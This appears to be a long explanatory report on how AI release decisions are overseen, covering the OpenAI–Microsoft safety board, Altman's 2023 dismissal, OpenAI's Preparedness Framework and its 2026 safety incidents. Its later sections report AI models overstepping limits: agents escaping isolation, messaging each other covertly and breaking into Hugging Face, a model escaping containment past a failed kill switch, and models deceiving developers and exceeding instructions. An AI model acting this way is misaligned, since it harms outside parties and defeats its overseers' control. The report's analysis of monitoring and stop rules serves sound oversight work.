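In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review powerful new models before either company released them. OpenAI built the models. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine, so a careless release by either company could hurt both.

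In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without this board's clearance, and OpenAI's directors found out only by chance. A year later the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board of directors.

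### How the joint board worked

Microsoft (2023) described the review in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit:

1. The two companies set capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or its use in a product.
2. Staff write up how they looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. The file may include evaluations by outsiders and adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave.
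3. The joint board reviews the model, including what it is capable of.
4. Microsoft separately tests the product built on the model, where it can add further safeguards.

Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. It did not disclose the thresholds, the names of the board's members, how many came from each company, or whether the board's approval was binding. The Deployment Safety Board gave each company a veto over the other's releases if members from both had to agree, but it was only advisory if either company could go ahead regardless.

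People at OpenAI seem to have treated the review as compulsory. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. An optional review would not have required that clearance. But because Microsoft controlled Bing, even a compulsory review needed some way to stop Microsoft from ignoring it.

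### The test in India

Microsoft's account of this test has changed. In February 2023 its new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, alarmed users with hostile messages. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that it had rattled users months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported similar problems in public tests dating to November 2022. Microsoft replied that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020", as quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. In that reply, Microsoft did not say which model people in India were using by late 2022.

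In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had run the tests without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the newspaper that the tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that the tests had involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

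Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, was summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft ran it anyway, without telling OpenAI's leadership at the time. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

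Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's independent directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had reported much the same story in 2025, adding that an employee stopped a director in the hallway after a six-hour meeting. The two accounts may share some sources.

Neither shows why Altman said nothing. He may have hidden the test or thought it unimportant. He may also not have known about it, if Microsoft kept it from OpenAI's leaders, but somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan, because they advised against it. By the time of the meeting, at least one employee knew that the review had been missed, and the directors had no regular way of hearing from that person.

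The Bing test in India exposed members of the public to faults that a review might have found. As with Axon's police trial of face recognition, people could tell themselves that a limited test wasn't a release.

In its 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft used Bing Chat as an example of how it manages risk. It described many rounds of expert testing, then a limited preview and a gradual release, but didn't mention India.

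### What Altman said about approvals

The directors also doubted what Altman told them about reviews at OpenAI itself. According to Hagey, he told a board meeting in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another independent director, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Altman could have confused finished reviews with pending ones, but the directors learned of the error only because Toner asked.

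They could have asked for it routinely. If the directors of the company with the file-deleting agent heard that the release committee had cleared it, they could ask for the signed decision and any objections, and wouldn't have to judge whether the chief executive was honest.

A third dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a memo accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about the model and the Deployment Safety Board. Murati's testimony supports part of this accusation. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review.

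Her answer doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records Sutskever testifying in October 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had once thought he knew, but he had relied on Murati's account and never spoken to Kwon about it.

At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His view of a board's duty is sensible, but he was answering a hypothetical, so his testimony is not evidence of what Altman did. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then.

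The verdict didn't settle the matter either. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft also has an internal review that applies whether or not a project uses an OpenAI model. Since 2019 its staff have had to report any proposed use of AI that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The Office of Responsible AI examines these cases and sets conditions, and a panel of experts from across the company advises on new or difficult ones. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply face recognition to a police force in California that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped.

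Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions from 2019 to 2023, about 300 of them in the last year. As with Google's totals, these figures don't show how many projects the reviewers stopped. A Responsible AI Council of senior executives, which Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired in 2023, handles the hardest questions.

By 2025 the review covered emerging technologies as well as sensitive uses. That November, Microsoft added a channel for employees to raise concerns about how it develops and deploys its technology, after reports that an Israeli military unit had used its cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. The reviewers can examine only the cases that reach them, and journalists had found the problem first in this case.

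### The power to dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI's directors had much more authority than any of these reviewers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the business that sold its products. Altman described OpenAI in 2023 as "an entirely independent company governed by the OpenAI Nonprofit" and said that Microsoft had no board seat (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*). A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could override them.

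By November 2023 the board had six members, and four votes were enough to remove Altman. The members who worked at OpenAI were Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair. The other three were Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo.

Getting four votes had taken a long time. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Altman was also discussing whether Toner, one of the directors who were supposed to supervise him, should leave the board. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing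 her.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo in an email that would disappear after it was read, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

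On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Toner later denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying outright, and said the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

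McCauley gave similar reasons under oath. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, that senior leaders had raised concerns about him, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

### Five days in November

The decision unravelled quickly:

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman then resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard just before the public did.
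- Saturday 18 November: Executives and investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. That day or the next, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic.
- Sunday 19 November: Talks about Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.
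- Monday 20 November: OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday 21 November: OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, with Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed the letter when it first appeared, and the number soon passed 700. They threatened to join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati, the board's main source of screenshots and its first choice of interim chief executive, also signed.

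Text messages that came out at the trial show that Altman was still in contact with Murati, one of the company's most senior executives, after the board dismissed him. He asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

Sutskever's testimony also confirms the substance of a remark for which the staff letter had criticized the board. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A director of a charity can defend that answer, since the charity exists to serve its mission and not to preserve a company. But it was a bad way to persuade people whose jobs depended on the company, and Sutskever disagreed with it in the circumstances.

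### Why the decision did not hold

McCauley had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors. It did in a narrow sense, because no investor could outvote the directors. But OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year. The dismissal also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares to another investor, Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

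Nadella's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees meant they could threaten to leave together and carry on with similar work at Microsoft. Before it, anyone who resigned in protest might have lost their salary, their shares and the chance to keep working with their colleagues. Nobody knows how many would have left, and some may have signed because everyone around them was signing. But with 700 signatures, testing the threat would have been very risky for the board.

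Employees and investors could therefore override the board, though no company rule gave them that power. Google's staff had used a similar power against Project Maven when they pressured the company into letting the contract lapse. OpenAI's staff used it to restore an executive, so such pressure doesn't reliably favour caution.

The directors might have kept control if they'd had another way to staff and fund the work. The talks with Anthropic may have offered one, but a board that looks for a new partner after dismissing its chief executive has started too late. Sutskever recalled that he opposed a merger, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that practical obstacles raised by Anthropic ended the talks almost at once. He didn't know which side had suggested the merger.

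The board's other weakness was its lack of independent information. The independent directors had other jobs and relied on management to tell them what OpenAI was doing. When they stopped trusting Altman, they turned to Sutskever, who relied heavily on Murati. This gave them a second account of events but no regular access to the company's records or staff. It also left them little they could say publicly. They could hardly publish private screenshots from Murati just after putting her in charge, and the staff had no reason to accept a general charge of dishonesty against a leader many of them admired.

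### The case against the directors

A less sympathetic explanation is that the directors used a legitimate power badly. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, supplied some of the best evidence for this. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described in the memo, and when asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing those people. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

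Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which might have made him more critical of the board. But he didn't withdraw his accusations, and his admissions reflect badly on his own work. He also corrected a published claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He badly misjudged them, even though he worked with them every day.

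The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and a committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, notifying the main people affected in advance or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

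Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which made it awkward for them to judge his dismissal. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Whether or not they were independent, the criticisms of the process are hard to dispute, because Sutskever's own testimony supports them.

WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is compatible with Toner's account, since she blamed dishonesty and not a dangerous model. But some of the statements that directors distrusted were about safety reviews, and a board that can't rely on such statements has a safety problem even if every model it knows of is harmless.

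The directors had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right about Altman, an open inquiry would have given Altman time to win over directors or have them removed. That could justify preparing in private, but it doesn't explain why they had so little ready after the vote. Beforehand, they could have hired their own lawyers to check the memo and prepared two or three examples they could publish without exposing their sources. They could also have asked Murati whether she would stay if the staff rebelled.

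The directors could also have suspended Altman for a month while outside lawyers investigated. Employees might have revolted anyway, but a suspension is much easier to reverse than a dismissal. It would also have let Altman answer the accusations before a final decision and given the staff a date by which to expect an explanation.

Dismissing Altman was a drastic response to a dispute that was partly about missing approvals. OpenAI later gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a single model. A delay of that kind would have been far easier for staff and investors to accept, and few employees would have threatened to leave for Microsoft over a release that was two weeks late.

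## OpenAI since 2024: who can delay a model

In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but had to reverse the decision within five days. OpenAI has since set up ways to hold back a single model. Staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends what to do, and management decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can require more safeguards or stop the release. An agreement with California's attorney general now backs the committee's power.

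Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, slowed work on a powerful model called Astra and withheld a later version of it. The company has rarely disclosed who made these decisions.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, a month after the failed dismissal, and called it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), dates from April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented danger.

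Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the framework, the decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has reached a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as trials by outside experts.
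3. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, what would prevent this and how much risk would remain.
4. The SAG recommends the release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model.
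6. The SSC can review the decision and demand information from management. The board can reverse the decision.

The SAG can neither veto nor delay a decision. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" because management may decide without its participation. This rule keeps reviewers from stalling, but it also lets management go ahead before they have finished reading. OpenAI could prevent both problems by giving the SAG a fixed number of days to review and letting management proceed only after that.

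Management also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. A member who often recommends against releases could lose their seat within a year. But the group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If people follow this rule, neither a product team nor a lawyer can exempt the team's model.

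Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", partly because OpenAI didn't state how confident it must be that the safeguards work. As a result, when the SAG and management disagree, both can claim to be applying the framework.

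If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google lets reviewers consider what rival models can already do, but the passages described earlier set no such minimum for its safeguards.

OpenAI can reopen a decision on two main grounds. It promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and it requires a new assessment for a major change, such as publishing a model's weights, if the old reports no longer fit. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so an engineer who doubts a release can check whether management followed that recommendation.

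### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework adds no internal approval step. The SAG's recommendations still inform the written case for accepting a risk, and OpenAI refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of how it decides on releases.

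The two differ in what they cover and what happens if OpenAI breaks them:

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Models inside the company | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Mainly external releases, and internal use in some cases |
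| If a model reaches the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release unless further safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Who handles changes | The SAG recommends and management decides | The legal department runs the process, and the SSC sees material changes |
| Penalty for breaking it | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation under California law |

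The last figure comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public. The campaign calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. This criticism is fair for the promise to halt development, which is missing from the document that the law enforces. It is less fair for the kinds of harm covered, because the newer framework applies to much smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control.

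The newer framework also requires OpenAI to write down the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting a risk might no longer hold. This requirement is close to a stop rule, and listing the conditions before a release makes them harder to dismiss afterwards.

OpenAI hadn't updated the Preparedness Framework by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and may have done so without changing it. Because the 2025 text predates the restructuring, anyone who relied on it alone would underestimate the SSC.

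### What OpenAI promised California

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities in the state and could have objected. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he agreed not to object in return for commitments, four of which determine who can stop a model.

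On safety and security issues, Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders, so a director can't justify a vote for release on the grounds that a delay would hurt the share price. But the same director could sincerely argue that an early release serves humanity, for instance by helping defenders repair their software before attackers find the flaws.

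Clause 9 requires a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right can be stronger than a power to halt, because a release that needs approval has to wait if the committee is busy or undecided, while a release that can only be halted goes ahead unless the members act in time. Not For Private Gain objects that the contract isn't public and that OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as safety and security. Whoever classifies a decision could keep it away from the committee, much as Axon's chief executive could by calling a police trial "research".

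Under clause 10, the chair of the SSC must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every company board and committee meeting and receives the same information as the company's directors. This access should make it harder for management to hide a missed review, as someone apparently did with Microsoft's test in India.

Clause 11 lets the committee require further safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. At the company with the file-deleting agent, a committee with this power could stop the agent even though its deletions met the company's lax standard.

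| Who | Membership | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | OpenAI leaders whom management appoints for a year | Recommends, and management can decide without it |
| Management | The chief executive or a designated person | Decides, including whether to accept the remaining risk |
| SSC | Directors of the nonprofit, with a chair from outside the company's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release, and has an approval right by contract |
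| Board | The nonprofit's directors, most of whom also direct the company | Can reverse management's decision |

The agreement doesn't give the chief executive any way to override the committee. But the nonprofit's board might be able to weaken the committee, because clause 11 requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before making material changes to its authority, not to get the attorney general's consent. The attorney general could then object publicly or go to court.

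### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, the chair of the SSC, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" the delay of a model. He said that many other times, members had asked for more information before their final review, which had also delayed models. According to Kolter, nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

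Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's SSC is more than an advisory body. It also shows how a request for data can work as an informal delaying veto. That seems healthy at OpenAI, since members should read the evidence before approving a model, and management has a reason to prepare it properly next time.

The committee's strength is still hard to judge. In the testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain, Kolter doesn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A lack of pushback from management could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for short delays that were easy to accept. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each delay's date, length and reason once the model is out.

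### The decision to keep testing before July

The worst failure of 2026 happened before anyone had proposed a release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for two months, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own reports:

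- In May a team noticed that agents which were supposed to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages. Nobody understood how serious this was.
- On 27 June staff who were responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
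- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI realised only after this that its own models were responsible, about a week after the break-in.

Unnamed responders gave the advice in June, but it isn't publicly known who accepted it, who allowed the tests to resume in July, or whether either decision went to a senior manager. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew of the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

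The people who decided to continue may have had sensible reasons, given what they knew. New models often behave strangely in tests, and an unidentified employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But people who get used to small incidents will need a bigger one before they stop anything.

OpenAI's main review also came at the wrong point. The steps in the Preparedness Framework begin when somebody wants to deploy a model, but the agents did their damage while no release decision was pending. OpenAI can choose to examine a model earlier, and must add safeguards during development if the model becomes Critical, but a team that only keeps a test running doesn't have to write a Capabilities Report or ask the SAG for a recommendation.

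After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the most useful change to the company's procedures. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

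The new rule requires responders to have a reason to continue an evaluation, whereas in June they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. The new default is better because a pause costs little compared with a break-in. If, to use invented figures, pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in costs $50 million, then by the same rule as for reopening a decision, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.2%. Few responders could honestly put the chance lower than that half an hour after a serious alarm.

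The rule gives working staff something like a delaying veto over an experiment, which neither the SAG nor most employees had before. OpenAI's post doesn't explain who may restart the activity or what they must show. If the head of a research team can restart it alone after an hour, the veto may not last long under a deadline. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so teams will be tempted to argue that their own work doesn't need it.

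### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when it first had to apply its strictest rule. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

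Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development", not just slow it, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to add this standard to the framework before any model reached that level. It hadn't done so, and in August some of Astra's training and evaluation continued under stricter controls while a large share of the work stayed paused.

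OpenAI can reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. By the time it confirmed that capability on 1 September, it had chosen and tested safeguards. This is a reasonable reading of the wording, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the Frontier Governance Framework that, out of caution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

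A complete halt might also have been a mistake, since people have to run a model to find out whether its safeguards work, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. The promise was probably too rigid to follow literally, so OpenAI followed it in part. OpenAI would have done better to list in advance what work could continue during a halt and who could approve exceptions. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them, and OpenAI improvised its exceptions in the same way.

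On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run of this kind, which it had held back longer than the rest. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the July break-in. OpenAI also ran a test based on that incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

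OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI called it the company's first model at the Critical level.

Under the 2025 rules, the decision to release Astra belonged to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he had designated. Neither the August post nor the 1 September post names that person, and the September post doesn't mention the SAG or the SSC. The SSC should have been involved if its approval right covers releases, but these posts don't show whether its members approved Astra, asked for changes or didn't object.

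Weeks later, on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

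These results conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model so far. The two sets of tests used different situations, so both may be accurate. Even so, conflicting independent results are the kind of evidence that should reopen a release decision under OpenAI's rule on failing safeguards. The SAG should at least compare the two sets of tests and tell management whether its recommendation still stands.

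### A second pause and a withheld model

On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

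According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot also reported that a kill switch had failed. Anyone with the authority to stop a model also needs a reliable way to do it, which the committee's legal powers do not provide.

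Condon attributes the decision to the company and doesn't name a person or committee. The condition for resuming is also weak, because "confident" doesn't specify a test, a date or a person who must be convinced. Staff who thought OpenAI had resumed too early would have nothing definite to point to. For the August pause, OpenAI did at least describe new security requirements that each piece of work had to meet before restarting.

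Three days after the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to do more than it was supposed to when pursuing a task. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

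This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts the claim that OpenAI was seeking publicity, since investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems.

Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Altman could have accepted a recommendation from the SAG, the SSC could have refused its approval, or the safety team could have persuaded the developers to withdraw the model before a formal review. Outsiders couldn't tell these apart, but only a refusal by the SSC against management's wishes would show that its veto works. Kolter's two formal requests don't show which happened, because he testified four months earlier.

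Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should make it alone, because each has a strong financial reason to release the best model on the market. An internal veto can't fully solve this problem, because if OpenAI holds back a model, a rival with a weaker committee can take its customers. Somebody will bring that up the next time OpenAI's staff argue about a release.

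OpenAI says it will use the same underlying model for future versions while it works on the faults. Those versions will give the SAG a proper reason to reconsider, provided staff rerun the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If staff also change the tests, reviewers will need to know whether any better results come from changes to the model or changes to the tests.

### New requirements for training and release

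OpenAI tightened several requirements during these months. Since August it has required stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout its training, not only before release. It also requires monitoring whenever staff use tools, such as the ability to run code, in training or evaluating a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring during other internal use with tools as well. OpenAI decided to release Astra to customers with similar monitoring, which can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

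These rules fix part of the problem the July incident exposed, because they apply before anyone proposes a release. In August, OpenAI promised to add them to the Preparedness Framework. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

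A technical stop button and a list of safeguards do not settle who may use the button or who may declare the safeguards adequate. Under the April 2025 framework, management decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Unless OpenAI changes that, the SAG will be able to advise on tougher requirements but not enforce them.

### The disputed preparedness team

The SAG and the SSC both depend on staff to find out what a model can do. OpenAI (2025) described its preparedness team as the group responsible for "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" advanced capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* before OpenAI had replied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026),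 OpenAI then disputed the report and said that the team remained.

Both sides could be describing the same reorganisation, because a company can move most of a team's members to other departments and keep the team's name, or merge the team into a larger one and continue its work. The practical questions are how many people still run the tests, whom they report to, and whether they can send a Capabilities Report to the SAG without a product manager's approval. Google's testers had similar worries when they learned they were moving to global affairs.

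OpenAI's decision rules would allow either arrangement, because they specify what reports the SAG must receive but don't guarantee a separate team to write them. The timing was unfortunate, since OpenAI's previous head of safety systems had announced their departure that July, days before the break-in.

### Part-time directors on overlapping boards

The members of the SSC are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had no chief executive and didn't hire people to give away money until March 2026. The directors who dismissed Altman had the same weakness. Kolter's right to attend company meetings is an improvement, but one person with other commitments can't check the records of a company that trains and tests models every day.

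Clause 13 of the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this clause to ask for a few full-time investigators with access to test logs, but whether it has done so is unknown.

The people on the two boards are a harder problem. The nonprofit's board is supposed to stop the company when the mission requires it, but in early September nine of its ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez, who runs a digital bank, and Robin Vince, who runs a large American bank, joined in July, and both banks are OpenAI customers. Such ties don't prove that anyone would vote badly, and people who run large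 companies may understand risk well.

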